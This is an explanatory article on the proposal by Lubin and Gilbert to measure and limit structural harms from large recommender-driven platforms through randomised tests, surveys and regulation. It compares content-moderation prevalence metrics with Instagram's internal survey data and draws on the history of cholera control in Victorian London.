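# Accountability infrastructure for societal-scale platforms: measuring effects and intervening before causes are certain

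## What accountability infrastructure means

Accountability infrastructure is the set of metrics, tests, rules and institutions that a society would need to assess and reduce the harms that very large digital platforms do to groups of people. Nathaniel Lubin, a former director of the Office of Digital Strategy under President Barack Obama, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert, an AI ethics researcher then at Cornell Tech, set out the policy concept in 2022 and 2023. In *Accountability Infrastructure*, Lubin and Gilbert (2023) define it as a system capable of assessing and mitigating societal harms to at-risk populations. They say a complete version would also include a way to select the harms and the metrics.

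The proposal concerns societal-scale platforms, which are services whose design choices can shift outcomes across a population because they have so many users. Most of them run on recommender systems, so the proposal is hard to follow without some idea of how those systems work.

### How a platform decides what to show

A recommender system picks a handful of items for each user from a stock far too large for anyone to look through. When someone opens the app, the system first gathers candidates, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. Models trained on past behaviour then estimate how the person would respond to each candidate: the chance of a like, a reply or a share, or the number of seconds of viewing. A formula that engineers call a value model turns these estimates into one score, usually a weighted sum:

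score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a predicted response, and each w is the weight the company gives that kind of response. The highest-scoring items go to the top of the feed, and whatever the person does next feeds into later predictions. On Instagram, late-stage ranking scores a few hundred candidates per request, according to *Baseline and Incremental* (2026).

The weights strongly affect how posts rank. In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted at the time. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics calculated that, taken at face value, the published weights counted a like as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered as 75. On those numbers, a 10 per cent chance of a like adds 0.05 to a post's score and a 1 per cent chance of a reply adds 0.27. Other things being equal,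 a post that draws a reply from one reader in a hundred would outrank a post that one reader in ten likes.

X, formerly Twitter, released new code on 20 January 2026, PPC Land reported. A model adapted from the Grok-1 language model now predicts engagements, but X still describes the final score as a weighted combination of those predictions. X kept this design in its May 2026 version.

Optimising for engagement means tuning the predictions and weights so that people respond more and stay longer. Few companies do only this. *Recommended Selves* (2026) quotes a remark that "No real platform optimizes solely for engagement", and one example it includes is a re-ranking step that stops a single account from filling the feed, though such variety typically serves longer-term engagement too. Companies can also use other signals, such as survey answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals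 in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a workshop of 18 experts from industry and academia, who concluded that these signals have much unrealised potential but are hard to scale, partly because good data is lacking.

Predicted engagement is an imperfect guide to what a person gets from a post. Instagram's like prediction has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's own past rate of liking, according to *Baseline and Incremental*. This means much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habit rather than the post. William Brady, a management scholar quoted by Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research (2026), also says that engagement-based ranking selectively pushes posts that appeal to outrage, moral conflict and negative emotion.

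### Targets and A/B tests

The people who tune these systems work to numerical targets. Many technology companies use "objectives and key results" (OKRs), which pair a goal with measurable signs of progress, and track them with key performance indicators (KPIs). Mark Zuckerberg reportedly relied on two measures to justify any significant update to Facebook's News Feed: how many users logged in on at least six days out of seven, and the total number of likes and comments. Product leaders and growth marketers pursue targets like these. Legal, policy and safety staff act as a counterweight, but their oversight mostly comes after the design decisions, according to Lubin and Gilbert.

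Companies run A/B tests to find out whether a product change affects a target. An A/B test is a randomised trial, the method medical researchers use to test drugs. A computer randomly assigns some users to the changed product and leaves others with the old one. Because the assignment is random, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. If the groups do not influence each other, a later difference between them that is too large to be chance is an effect of the change. The size of that difference is an effect estimate, and it holds whether or not anyone knows the causal mechanism, the chain of steps that produced the effect. For example, if users who get a new autoplay feature sleep ten minutes less than the comparison group, the company knows that autoplay reduces sleep even if it does not know why. Teams also keep holdouts, randomly chosen users who receive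 no changes for a set period, to measure the combined effect of many small changes.

Reading a platform's code cannot replace an A/B test. The code Twitter released in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that this did not multiply their reach by the same amount, because reach depends on a feedback loop between users and the algorithm. Only Twitter could know the true figure, and only if it had run the A/B test. The newer code may reveal even less. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann observed that earlier versions openly showed preferences for Elon Musk's posts, whereas the current one leaves the selection to a trained model.

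Platforms hold both the means to measure their effects and most of the results. Lubin, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Social Media Harm Abatement* that companies regularly run randomised trials on their products, while independent scientists can rarely run one on a platform without the company's cooperation.

### Where the concept came from

Lubin and Gilbert first made their case in an essay that MIT Technology Review published on 9 August 2022. CHAI, Gilbert's research centre at Berkeley, summarised it in *Social Media is Polluting Society. Content Moderation Alone Won’t Fix the Problem* (2022). Lubin and Gilbert argued that even perfect content moderation would miss a set of problems that people mistake for moderation problems. They argued that governments should treat social media companies as potential polluters of the social fabric and measure how the companies' choices affect populations,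 perhaps through a body like the US Environmental Protection Agency or the Food and Drug Administration.

The name appeared later that year on a conference poster, *Accountability Infrastructure for Recommender Systems*. Lubin and Gilbert (2022) asked major platforms to build randomised trials that would produce metrics of harm. They wrote that a federal agency or "social media czar" might someday be necessary, but not until data tied harms to specific design decisions.

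The full paper followed in June 2023. By then the two had a detailed scheme of metrics and tests. They wrote that the example of public health suggested the need for an agency to set targets and conduct inspections, but they still hoped companies would adopt the scheme voluntarily. Lubin also presented the idea to general readers in The Atlantic, where he compared the internet to a city's sanitation system. In the Berkman Klein Center's (2023) summary, posts are the water, websites are the pumps and unintended feedback loops are the risk of infection. The 2025 paper by Lubin and colleagues adapts the approach to lawsuits, where a court order or settlement could require a company to measure and abate harm.

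### The two claims

Lubin and Gilbert make two central claims in their 2023 paper: that "the capacity to observe causal connections in the form of actionable metrics" is needed first, even before robust causal explanations exist, and that researchers must develop those explanations "in tandem with infrastructure for interventions and policy-setting".

The claim about metrics depends on the difference between an effect and its mechanism. In the autoplay example, the ten lost minutes are an observed causal effect. The mechanism might be that people lose track of time, stay up for a particular kind of video, or wake to notifications. Lubin and Gilbert want to observe the effect before explaining it. They call a metric "actionable" if product teams can use it while still deciding what to build, since a later audit affects design only if someone applies its findings to the next decision.

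The other claim is about institutions that can choose which harms matter, check the tests and require a remedy. Lubin and Gilbert want these institutions to develop alongside the science. Their model is nineteenth-century public health, in which ways of controlling disease developed over the same decades as the theory of what caused it.

The paper includes knowledge of causal mechanisms in its list of what public health required, along with the means to intervene and precise goals. Under its proposal, the capacity to measure would come early, but limits on a company would take effect only after someone had demonstrated harm to a population.

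### Acute and structural harm

The scheme depends on distinguishing acute harms from structural harms. An acute harm is damage that one person or system does to another through a discrete act over a short time. Lubin and Gilbert give harassment and threats, self-harm content, copyright infringement and pornography as examples. A structural harm is an adverse effect on a defined population that builds up over time through exposure to a series of damaging objects or systems. Their examples are discrimination, reduced belief in institutions and harm to mental health. A population can be any group whose members share a place or some other attribute and whom a platform influences in similar ways, such as teenage girls in one state.

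Acute and structural harms differ in how the damage comes about, so the same subject can involve both. A video that encourages self-harm is an acute harm, while a rise in depression among users who have scrolled through thousands of inoffensive videos is a structural one, and there may be no single video to blame. Lubin and Gilbert worry most about harms that reinforce themselves. If comparing themselves with others lowers people's mood, and low mood makes them use the app more, then a system tuned for engagement will keep doing what lowers their mood because it increases use.

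Their 2022 poster illustrated structural harm with an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, published in 2014. The researchers filtered negative posts out of some people's feeds and positive posts out of others', filtered a third group's at random, and compared what everyone then wrote. They concluded that moods are contagious. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking change can have a measurable emotional effect on a large group. It is weaker evidence of harm, because a change in the wording of posts does not amount to an injury.

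### The contrast with the attention economy

Lubin and Gilbert present their proposal as a rival to the attention economy, their term for the systematic pursuit of revenue, typically from advertising, by maximising the time users spend. Its goal is population health rather than user attention. Overseers now look for acute harm in outputs, meaning the individual items a platform carries, but Lubin and Gilbert would look for structural harm in outcomes, meaning what happens to the people exposed.

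Moderators check whether a post breaks a written rule, whereas accountability infrastructure would involve measuring whether a product, or this quarter's changes to it, made a group of people worse off. Interventions would therefore constrain the system's behaviour rather than moderate content. Alongside its engagement metrics, a company would calculate measures of harm, which would act as a kind of circuit breaker on the feedback loop. Designers would still decide which features to build, but if a comparison of the whole product with a holdout showed harm, the company would return to the last tested version.

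The contrast is less stark in practice. Lubin and Gilbert write that where nobody can show a compelling harm, their system reduces to the attention economy, and companies may maximise profit or anything else they like. They expect most products to pass quite easily.

### Which services count

Lubin and Gilbert use "platform" broadly, for any web interface through which users can generate, upload and share content at scale. Their examples include Facebook, YouTube, Reddit, Twitter, Pinterest, Instagram, Discord, TikTok and the open-source network Mastodon. They also include the image generator DALL-E; ChatGPT, which was then about seven months old; and search engines such as Bing that had begun to incorporate the same technology. They thought regulators would have to judge these AI tools, like feeds, by their aggregate effects on identifiable groups rather than one use at a time.

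Elsewhere they stretch the term further. The recommendation algorithm of Netflix would be open to assessment, they say, though the films themselves would not, and so in principle would the system that decides which articles a large newspaper promotes in its app. Neither depends on users uploading anything. What seems to matter is automated selection at great scale, and the obligations they sketch rise with the number of monthly users:

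| Monthly users | Suggested obligation |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Submit a plan for measuring possible structural harms |
| 10 million | Collect data on them consistently |
| 50 million | Quarterly, enforceable assessments of the product's overall effects |
| 100 million | Monthly assessments, plus tests of specific rollouts in any part of the product with at least 50 million users |

### Two alternatives

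Suppose a company changes its ranking so that teenage girls see many more fitness videos, and their average score on a depression questionnaire gets slightly worse. Under content review, moderators judge individual posts against written rules and remove or demote those that break them. They would probably find nothing wrong with the videos. Lubin and Gilbert consider content review essential for acute harms and credit it with meaningful progress against child sexual abuse material and terrorist material. But they argue that even flawless reviewers could not see an effect on a population, because it is not a property of any one post.

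The other alternative is to wait for a fully established causal model before regulating. *How to Assess Platform Impact on Mental Health and Civic Norms* (Lubin and Gilbert, 2023) describes a debate in which the US Surgeon General argued in May 2023 that platforms foment systemic harms, while the Washington Post's editorial board held that the "results aren't in yet". There is a sensible case for waiting. Unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online, rather than result from it, and a rule aimed at the wrong cause could achieve nothing or take away something that users value. In the fitness example, researchers would keep studying whether and how such videos lower mood while the new ranking stayed in place.

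But Lubin and Gilbert do require some proof that a product does harm, since their limits bind only after an effect has been demonstrated. They don't require a complete explanation of how the product causes it. They doubt that this proof will emerge without a requirement to look for it, because outsiders have little access to platforms and companies have little reason to investigate. They would therefore have the company include the questionnaire in its own A/B test and have independent reviewers check the result. Giving researchers large amounts of platform data without such a requirement, they write, would be like handing over the outcomes of a drug trial without specifying which participants received the drug and which the placebo.

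## What content review measures and what it leaves out

Content review begins with the community standards each platform publishes, which define what people may not post or do there. A bullying rule might forbid threats and degrading remarks about a private person while allowing ordinary rudeness. The company uses complaints from users and software trained on past examples to find posts that may break the rules. A reviewer or the software then decides what to do with each post. The person who posted it can usually appeal, and someone reviews it again.

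Very few bad experiences lead to a removal. Arturo Bejar (2023), a former Facebook engineering director who returned to Instagram as a consultant, emailed figures to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2021 and later released the email in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*. He wrote that about half of Instagram's users had a bad or harmful experience in any given week, that 1 per cent of those users reported it, and that the company took the content down for 2 per cent of those who reported. Out of 10,000 people with a bad experience, 100 would report it and two would see the content removed. Some of the other 9,998 had problems that no moderator could fix, such as seeing too many adverts, so the figure overstates the failure of review.

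Complaints have mattered more since January 2025, when Meta announced that its software would search only for illegal and severe violations and that the company would wait for users to report milder ones. Meta said its systems had been removing too many harmless posts. But if only about 1 per cent of people complain, reviewers will never see most of the milder cases.

### The prevalence metric

Companies track rule-breaking content with a prevalence metric:

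prevalence = views of rule-breaking content ÷ all views of content

The company cannot check every view, so it draws a random sample and has trained raters judge each item against the policy. If they find 80 violations in 100,000 sampled views, the estimated prevalence is 0.08 per cent. The margin of error is about 0.02 percentage points either way, so a sample of that size could not reliably detect a fall from 0.08 to 0.07 per cent.

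Prevalence is estimated from a random sample, so it includes violations that the software missed and nobody reported. Posts count in proportion to their views, so a threat that a moderator removes before anyone reads it adds nothing. Product teams can also compare prevalence between the two groups in an A/B test to find out whether a new detection tool reduces it. Counts of removed posts are much less informative. Meta reported removing 49.2 million child sexual exploitation posts from Facebook in 2023, but Motyl, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Making Social Media Safer Requires Meaningful Transparency*, point out that almost nobody might have seen those posts, or all two billion users might have.

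A larger sample would not fix the metric's other limits. Raters apply the company's own rules, so a post that complies with them counts as harmless however much it hurts someone. A company can lower its reported prevalence by narrowing a rule, without changing anyone's feed. Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, so its figures for that category from before and after the change are hard to compare. The metric also counts a death threat the same as a milder violation. Because it counts views, it does not show how many people saw the material or how often each person did. Instagram puts the prevalence of suicide and self-injury content below 0.05 per cent, but Motyl and colleagues say this could still mean hundreds of millions of exposures. They want companies to publish total exposures, the number of people exposed and the number heavily exposed.

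### Why 0.08 per cent and 11 per cent can both be true

Facebook once reported that 0.08 per cent of content views broke its bullying and harassment policy. Lubin and colleagues note that, in surveys, 11 per cent of 13-to-15-year-olds said someone had bullied them in the past seven days. These figures can't be meaningfully compared as a ratio, because the first is a share of views and the second is a share of people.

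Suppose 1,000 teenagers each view 500 items a week. (A typical Instagram user can view thousands a month.) At a prevalence of 0.08 per cent, 400 of their 500,000 views are of content that breaks the bullying rule. Eleven per cent of the group is 110 teenagers, and 400 views are enough for each of them to see three or four violating items. Both figures could therefore hold for the same teenagers in the same week.

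Neither prevalence nor the number of people exposed can be calculated from the other, because one person can see several violating posts. If the 400 violating views were spread at random across the group, about 330 teenagers would see at least one. If ten teenagers accounted for all of them, each would see 40, and prevalence would still be 0.08 per cent. Some of those who saw the posts would also be witnessing an insult aimed at someone else, which is different from being its target.

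Differences in definition widen the gap, because a company's rules cover only some of the experiences that a survey counts. The 11 per cent matches a result from Instagram's Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey, whose questions appear in slides that entered the court record in January 2024 (Instagram, 2024). Researchers asked whether anyone had insulted or disrespected the user, contacted them inappropriately, damaged their reputation, threatened them, or excluded them. When Bejar's 16-year-old daughter posted about cars, someone commented "Get back to the kitchen". It upset her deeply, but he judged it far from a policy violation. Such a comment would count in the survey but not in the prevalence figure.

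Some bullying involves no public post. A group that leaves someone out may create nothing for a rater to sample, and a sample drawn only from feeds and comments misses private messages. Among users who said they had been bullied, 60.1 per cent said it happened in direct messages, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, an analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

The two figures also cover different apps and populations. Facebook's covers users of every age, while the survey's covers young teenagers on Instagram, so the gap doesn't prove that Facebook miscounted. But a parent who reads "0.08 per cent" as the chance of a child being bullied will be badly misled.

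### What Instagram's own survey found

Instagram ran the BEEF survey between 27 June and 8 July 2021, and almost 240,000 users took part, by CCDH's count. The survey grew out of Bejar's efforts to get the company to set goals for reducing bad experiences as users defined them. It covered 22 issues, and each person was asked about five of them, chosen at random. For each one they could answer "yes, during the last 7 days", "yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "no". The middle option was included because people who can only choose between yes and no tend to report older incidents as recent ones, according to notes on an older company survey that used the same answers.

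Among 13-to-15-year-olds, the shares who answered "yes, during the last 7 days" included these:

| What Instagram asked about | Ages 13 to 15 |
|---|---|
| Feeling worse about yourself because of other people's posts | 21% |
| Seeing nudity or sexual images you did not want to see | 19% |
| Receiving unwanted sexual advances | 13% |
| Being the target of bullying | 11% |
| Seeing someone harm themselves or threaten to | 8% |
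| Seeing someone try to buy or sell drugs | 4% |

In this age group, 27.4 per cent of girls felt worse about themselves because of others' posts, compared with 14.6 per cent of boys, but more boys than girls reported being bullied (14.4 per cent compared with 8.6 per cent). Across all ages, 93.8 per cent of people who received unwanted advances did not know the sender, and 68.6 per cent said the advances came through direct messages. Users who saw hate speech or self-harm, or who received unwanted advances, typically did so three or four times in the week.

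The most quoted result is that 51.6 per cent of respondents reported at least one issue in the past week. CCDH describes the 22 issues as kinds of online harm, but they included too many adverts, trouble posting a picture and the app crashing. However, each person answered only five of the 22 questions, so the share who had experienced any of the issues must have been higher.

The age figures in Bejar's email to Zuckerberg are also easy to misread. The email put the share of young teenagers who had been bullied at 21.8 per cent, twice the figure in the table. Bejar later explained that his age figures were unadjusted, meaning they were shares of those who had reported at least one bad experience rather than of everyone that age. About 54 per cent of 13-to-15-year-olds had reported one, and 54 per cent of 21.8 is roughly 12, close to the adjusted figure of 11 per cent.

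Meta's executives have a more basic objection. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a March 2025 deposition, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). A Meta spokesperson stressed that the nudity figure came from a survey and not from a review of posts. The objection has some merit, because people misremember and disagree about what counts as disrespect. Only 67.5 per cent of BEEF respondents reached the age question at the end, and those who gave up may have differed from those who finished. Lubin and colleagues, who favour such surveys, concede that the answers are harder to collect and calibrate than engagement data, and that measures of content and behaviour are likely to respond more to a product change.

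For some harms, though, the user's report is the best evidence. Whether a sexual advance was unwanted depends on the person who received it, and a rater who reads the message later knows less. Measuring prevalence also involves judgement, because people have to write the rule and apply it.

Subjective answers are also less of a problem when researchers compare randomly chosen groups, because faulty memory and loose definitions should affect both groups about equally. Instagram asked both ordinary users and a holdout group that had not received its well-being teams' recent changes many of the BEEF questions. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Users who had the changes were less likely to report disturbing violence or trouble posting, and more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. These differences remained after a correction for testing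 many questions at once. Instagram's researchers were already using people's own reports to estimate the effects of product changes, which is close to what Lubin and Gilbert propose.

Outsiders can ask the same kinds of question without a company's permission. The University of Southern California's Neely Center surveys adults about their experiences on different platforms, and found that Nextdoor, a neighbourhood network, produced a disproportionate number of negative ones. For *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a nationally representative survey because earlier research lacked a standard measure suitable for public health monitoring. Such surveys can track harm, but without access to a platform's randomised experiments they cannot easily show which design decision caused it.

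### Borderline content

Borderline content comes close to breaking a rule without doing so, like a cruel joke that stops short of the company's definition of harassment. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that are closer to the limit of what is allowed, wherever the company draws that limit. A system that ranks by predicted engagement will therefore tend to promote borderline posts.

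Facebook had evidence by 2018 that users rated borderline posts as harmful as posts that broke the rules. The evidence came from an internal study that Bejar released. In another leaked Facebook study, more than 70 per cent of users said they saw content they wanted less of, often within five minutes of starting to scroll.

A stricter rule would remove some of these posts, but if Zuckerberg was right, the most engaging posts would then be the ones just inside the new limit. It would also remove more legitimate speech. Zuckerberg's answer was to train software to recognise borderline posts and show them to fewer people. That addresses the incentive directly, but it is a change to ranking, and prevalence could not show whether it worked because views of borderline posts never counted as violations. Halving those views would leave the number of violating views unchanged.

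### What perfect enforcement would leave

If reviewers caught every violation before anyone saw it, prevalence would be zero, but the app would still have the same ranking formula, notifications and endless feed. Evidence from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta suggests that substantial problems could remain. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites an internal report showing that Meta knew as early as 2018 that autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications were "addictive-like". According to a company presentation from August 2022, 18.3 per cent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use, and 7.4 per cent were using the app at hours likely to displace sleep. Usage data like this cannot prove that the app caused the lost sleep, because some of those teenagers might have been awake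 anyway.

Recommendations can do harm even when every post is innocent. In June 2019, Meta's staff found that 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to groomers (adults who approach children for sexual purposes) were teenagers. A teenager's account might contain only holiday photographs, so a moderator would find nothing to remove, even though Instagram had endangered the teenager by recommending the account to a groomer.

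The court found that Meta's published prevalence reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young users. It relied partly on expert testimony from Lubin that the reports assess "Meta's own compliance with its own ability to detect problems". That is a fair description of removal counts, which include only what the company finds, but it is less fair to prevalence, which is estimated from a random sample that also picks up violations the company missed. The stronger criticism of prevalence is that Meta's rules determine what counts as a problem.

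Meta itself has gone beyond content review. In September 2024 it announced Instagram Teen Accounts and said it would enrol all teenagers automatically. *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), a report by the children's advocacy group Fairplay, lists the features Meta described, including stricter messaging settings, a prompt to leave after 60 minutes and muted notifications from 10 pm to 7 am. These features could plausibly improve sleep or reduce contact from strangers, but a prevalence report would not measure either effect. According to Motyl and colleagues, it is nearly impossible for outside researchers to evaluate whether the accounts work.

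### The case for content review

Content review is still necessary. An image of child abuse does damage every time someone views it, and reviewers don't need to estimate its effect on a population before taking it down. They can also act within hours, while a trial that measures mental health may take months. Companies can extend their rules when they learn of a gap. According to Claims Journal, Meta said in late 2025 that it would remove images and videos containing nudity from what teenagers see, with exceptions for medical and educational material. That covers much of what the 19 per cent had complained about four years earlier.

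Some of the failures come from spending too little on review. Paul Barrett of New York University argued in 2020 that Facebook should double its number of moderators and stop outsourcing the work. Many companies have since cut their safety teams. The New Mexico judgment shows one consequence of limiting human review. A commander of the state's internet crimes unit testified that about 75 per cent of Meta's tips about child exploitation required a warrant before officers could open them, because no Meta employee had looked at the material first. He said most of the tips were junk. More reviewers would help with this problem and catch more of the bullying that existing rules forbid, but they would not stop a platform from sending notifications at 2 am.

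In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Evelyn Douek argued that lawyers too often picture moderators as judges deciding individual cases, with appeals as the main safeguard. On a large platform, she wrote, the important choices come earlier, when the company designs its processes and decides how much error to accept. She proposed that regulators require platforms to produce annual moderation plans and to separate the staff who enforce rules from those with commercial or political interests in the outcome. Kate Klonick replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that scholars had long understood moderation as a system, and that few of them held the view Douek attacked.

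Klonick mainly disputes whether the idea was new, which does not refute Douek's practical point that correcting errors one by one will not reveal why a system keeps making them. Like Lubin and Gilbert, Douek is interested in patterns across millions of decisions. But her remedies are mostly procedural, and a company could follow them all without finding out whether its product makes teenagers sleep less.

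## Why build measurement and intervention before causes are understood

A company can learn from an A/B test that a feature reduces teenagers' sleep long before anyone knows how. The case for building institutions early depends on this difference between knowing that a feature has an effect and knowing the mechanism. Public debate often confuses both with the weaker observation that heavy users are unhappier than light ones.

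### Association, effect and mechanism

An association is a pattern in which two things vary together. In a typical example from Gallup's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), wellbeing across 47 countries is much lower among young students who spend over seven hours a day on social media than among those who spend under an hour. This does not show what would happen if the heavy users cut down. *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) points out that low mood probably leads people to use social media more. Events such as a pandemic can also affect both mood and screen use.

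An effect estimate isolates what the product itself does, whereas the gap between heavy and light users mixes that effect with everything else that separates the two groups:

observed gap = effect of heavy use on the heavy users + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose heavy users average 12 points on a depression questionnaire and light users average 8. If the heavy users would have averaged 11 after cutting down, heavy use accounts for one point of the gap and other differences account for three. Nobody can observe that 11, because the same people cannot be both heavy and light users at the same time. Random assignment avoids this problem because it creates groups with no pre-existing gap, on average.

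Knowing the causal mechanism as well as the effect makes it easier to predict what an untested feature will do, and to choose a remedy that removes the harm and little else. In experiments summarised by Gallup, people who cut back on social media or deactivated their accounts reported more happiness and less anxiety. Muting notifications at night might achieve most of that benefit if people felt better because they slept more, but it would achieve very little if they felt better because they stopped comparing themselves with others.

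An effect estimate alone is not enough to make that choice. It also applies only to the people, period and product version tested, and companies change their products constantly.

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that observational studies of social media often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects. They do not conclude that the worries are overblown, partly because trials on individuals can miss harms that spread through a society.

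### The argument in seven steps

Lubin and Gilbert do not number the steps of their argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. The design of a very large platform may be making some groups of people worse off. An association is enough to support "may".
2. Companies can run the tests that would settle the matter, outsiders mostly cannot, and the companies have little reason to look. This is a claim about access and incentives, so it needs no causal knowledge of the harm.
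3. Measurement systems take time to build, and researchers need them to find mechanisms as well as effects. Society should start building them once harm is a serious possibility, for which an association is again enough.
4. If a test shows that a design harms a defined group, changing the design back should reduce the harm, whatever the explanation. This needs an effect estimate.
5. Harm continues while scientists search for the mechanism, and the product may have changed by the time they find it. This also needs an effect estimate, since without one nobody knows that there is a harm to stop.
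6. A regulator may therefore impose a limit when it has a large enough effect estimate, without waiting for the mechanism.
7. Researchers should keep looking for the mechanism, because it would allow more precise remedies and help designers avoid the same harm in new products.

Step 3 is the easiest to accept, because measurement is useful under almost any policy. Lubin and Gilbert give the example of a carmaker with a poor safety record. Competition might push it to improve, but buyers can't compare cars until someone they trust has assessed them.

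Step 4 is weaker than it looks, because some effects persist after their cause is removed. If autoplay makes people sleep ten minutes less, removing it will probably restore that sleep. But a group of friends who moved their social life onto an app will not necessarily move it back when the company withdraws a feature.

### What London knew about cholera

The main precedent is nineteenth-century public health. Lubin and Gilbert describe a progression in which states gained the means to intervene in whole populations, new evidence pointed to unsuspected causes, early policies tested those ideas, and standards of population health finally determined which measures were acceptable. They think platforms have now reached the stage of new evidence. Their account of cholera in London is right in outline but wrong in some details, and correcting those details affects what the precedent can prove.

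England began registering deaths nationally in 1837, and the physician William Farr soon took charge of analysing the returns. Cholera killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848 and 1849. Farr compared districts and found that the death rate fell steadily with height above the Thames, from about 100 per 10,000 people in the lowest areas to fewer than 10 in the highest. He took this as support for the miasma theory, which held that foul air from rotting matter caused disease, because the air was foulest by the river. But low-lying districts also tended to have the dirtiest drinking water, so a real and very regular association seemed to confirm a false theory.

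The physician John Snow had argued since 1849 that people caught cholera by swallowing something from the excreta of earlier victims. In September 1854 he investigated an outbreak around Broad Street in Soho that killed more than 500 people in ten days. The deaths clustered around a public pump. In a nearby workhouse with its own well, only five of 535 inmates died. Snow persuaded parish officials to remove the pump's handle. By then many residents had fled and the outbreak was fading, and Snow wrote that it was impossible to tell whether the well was still dangerous.

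Lubin and Gilbert call the Broad Street inquiry the first natural experiment in public health. Snow's stronger natural experiment took place south of the river, where two companies ran pipes down many of the same streets. The Southwark and Vauxhall company drew its water from the Thames at Battersea, among London's sewage. The Lambeth company had moved its intake upstream in 1852. Neighbours who breathed the same air were therefore drinking different water, and few had chosen their supplier with cholera in mind. When residents didn't know which company supplied them, Snow tested the water for salt, because Southwark and Vauxhall's contained about forty times as much. He published these results for the first seven weeks of the 1854 epidemic:

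| Water company | Houses supplied | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 38 |

The death rate was more than eight times as high in houses with the dirtier water supply. Snow's comparison comes close to an effect estimate, although nobody had assigned the supplies at random, and he made it without being able to identify the organism responsible.

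Snow did have a theory, though. Cholera attacked the gut first, so he reasoned that its victims must have swallowed the cause, and this led him to study water. Farr had excellent data but a worse idea of where to look. A rough guess about the mechanism can be very useful in deciding what to measure, even before anyone can prove it.

### What Snow's contemporaries accepted

Snow convinced few influential people. A scientific committee of the government's General Board of Health reviewed the Broad Street outbreak in 1855 and rejected his explanation. That same year, the medical journal The Lancet ridiculed him for telling Parliament that foul-smelling trades such as bone-boiling did not spread epidemics. Henry Whitehead, a local curate, set out to prove Snow wrong but changed his mind after months of interviewing residents. Whitehead's inquiries led to the discovery of a leaking cesspool less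 than a yard from the well.

John Simon, the Board's medical officer, repeated the comparison of the water companies on a larger scale in 1856. He found that Southwark and Vauxhall's customers had died at about three and a half times the rate of Lambeth's. Simon accepted that dirty water made cholera much deadlier, but he did not yet accept Snow's account of how, which makes him a better example for Lubin and Gilbert than Snow.

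Parliament had already acted without either man's figures. In 1852 it passed a law requiring London's water companies to stop drawing from the tidal Thames by 1855, because the water was filthy and people thought it unwholesome.

In the hot summer of 1858, the smell of sewage in the Thames became so bad that newspapers called it the Great Stink. Joseph Bazalgette, chief engineer of the Metropolitan Board of Works since 1856, had already drawn up plans for a sewer system, but they had stalled in a dispute with the government over where the sewage should go. Lubin and Gilbert instead write that he was put in charge of designing the system in response to the Stink. When the stench reached the Houses of Parliament, legislators passed a law within weeks that ended the government's veto and let the Board borrow £3 million. The institution, the engineer and the plans were ready when the political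 will arrived, which is good evidence for building capacity early.

Most of those legislators feared the smell. Bazalgette's sewers still helped protect drinking water, because they caught waste before it reached the central Thames and carried it miles downstream. When cholera returned in 1866, it killed more than 5,000 people, most of them in the East End, where the new system was unfinished and a water company had supplied water from contaminated reservoirs. Farr had by then come to accept that water spread cholera, and he used the death registers to trace the outbreak to that company. Robert Koch did not identify the cholera bacterium as the cause until 1884.

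### When the wrong theory did damage

A decade before the Great Stink, the miasma theory led to a policy that probably killed people. Edwin Chadwick, the leading sanitary reformer, told a parliamentary committee in 1846 that all smell was disease. The sewer commission he dominated wanted waste away from houses as quickly as possible, so it closed cesspools and flushed the sewers into the Thames, where several companies drew drinking water. Nobody can separate the effect of the flushing from the other causes of the 1848–49 cholera epidemic, but the flushing put more sewage into the water supply while the disease was spreading.

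Hamburg shows how a mistaken theory can also justify delay. Many of the city's doctors followed Max von Pettenkofer, a Munich scientist who thought local soil conditions mattered more than drinking water, and Hamburg put off building a filtration plant. Cholera killed about 8,600 people there in 1892. The neighbouring town of Altona took its water from the Elbe downstream of Hamburg's sewage but filtered it through sand, and had far fewer deaths. Koch had published his discovery of the cholera bacterium eight years earlier, but knowing the mechanism had not been enough to make Hamburg act.

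The belief that smells cause disease thus supported both Chadwick's flushing and Bazalgette's sewers, so people could not tell the good policy from the bad one by their confidence in the theory. They could eventually do so by counting deaths and matching them to the water each household drank. This history is a reason to measure while intervening rather than to intervene on conviction alone.

### Where the comparison with platforms breaks down

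Victorian reformers disagreed about what caused cholera but agreed on the goal of reducing deaths. Lubin and Gilbert acknowledge that this agreement made it easier to judge a policy before anyone knew the mechanism. For platforms, they propose starting with mental health and social trust, which they describe as apolitical goals that no group could credibly oppose.

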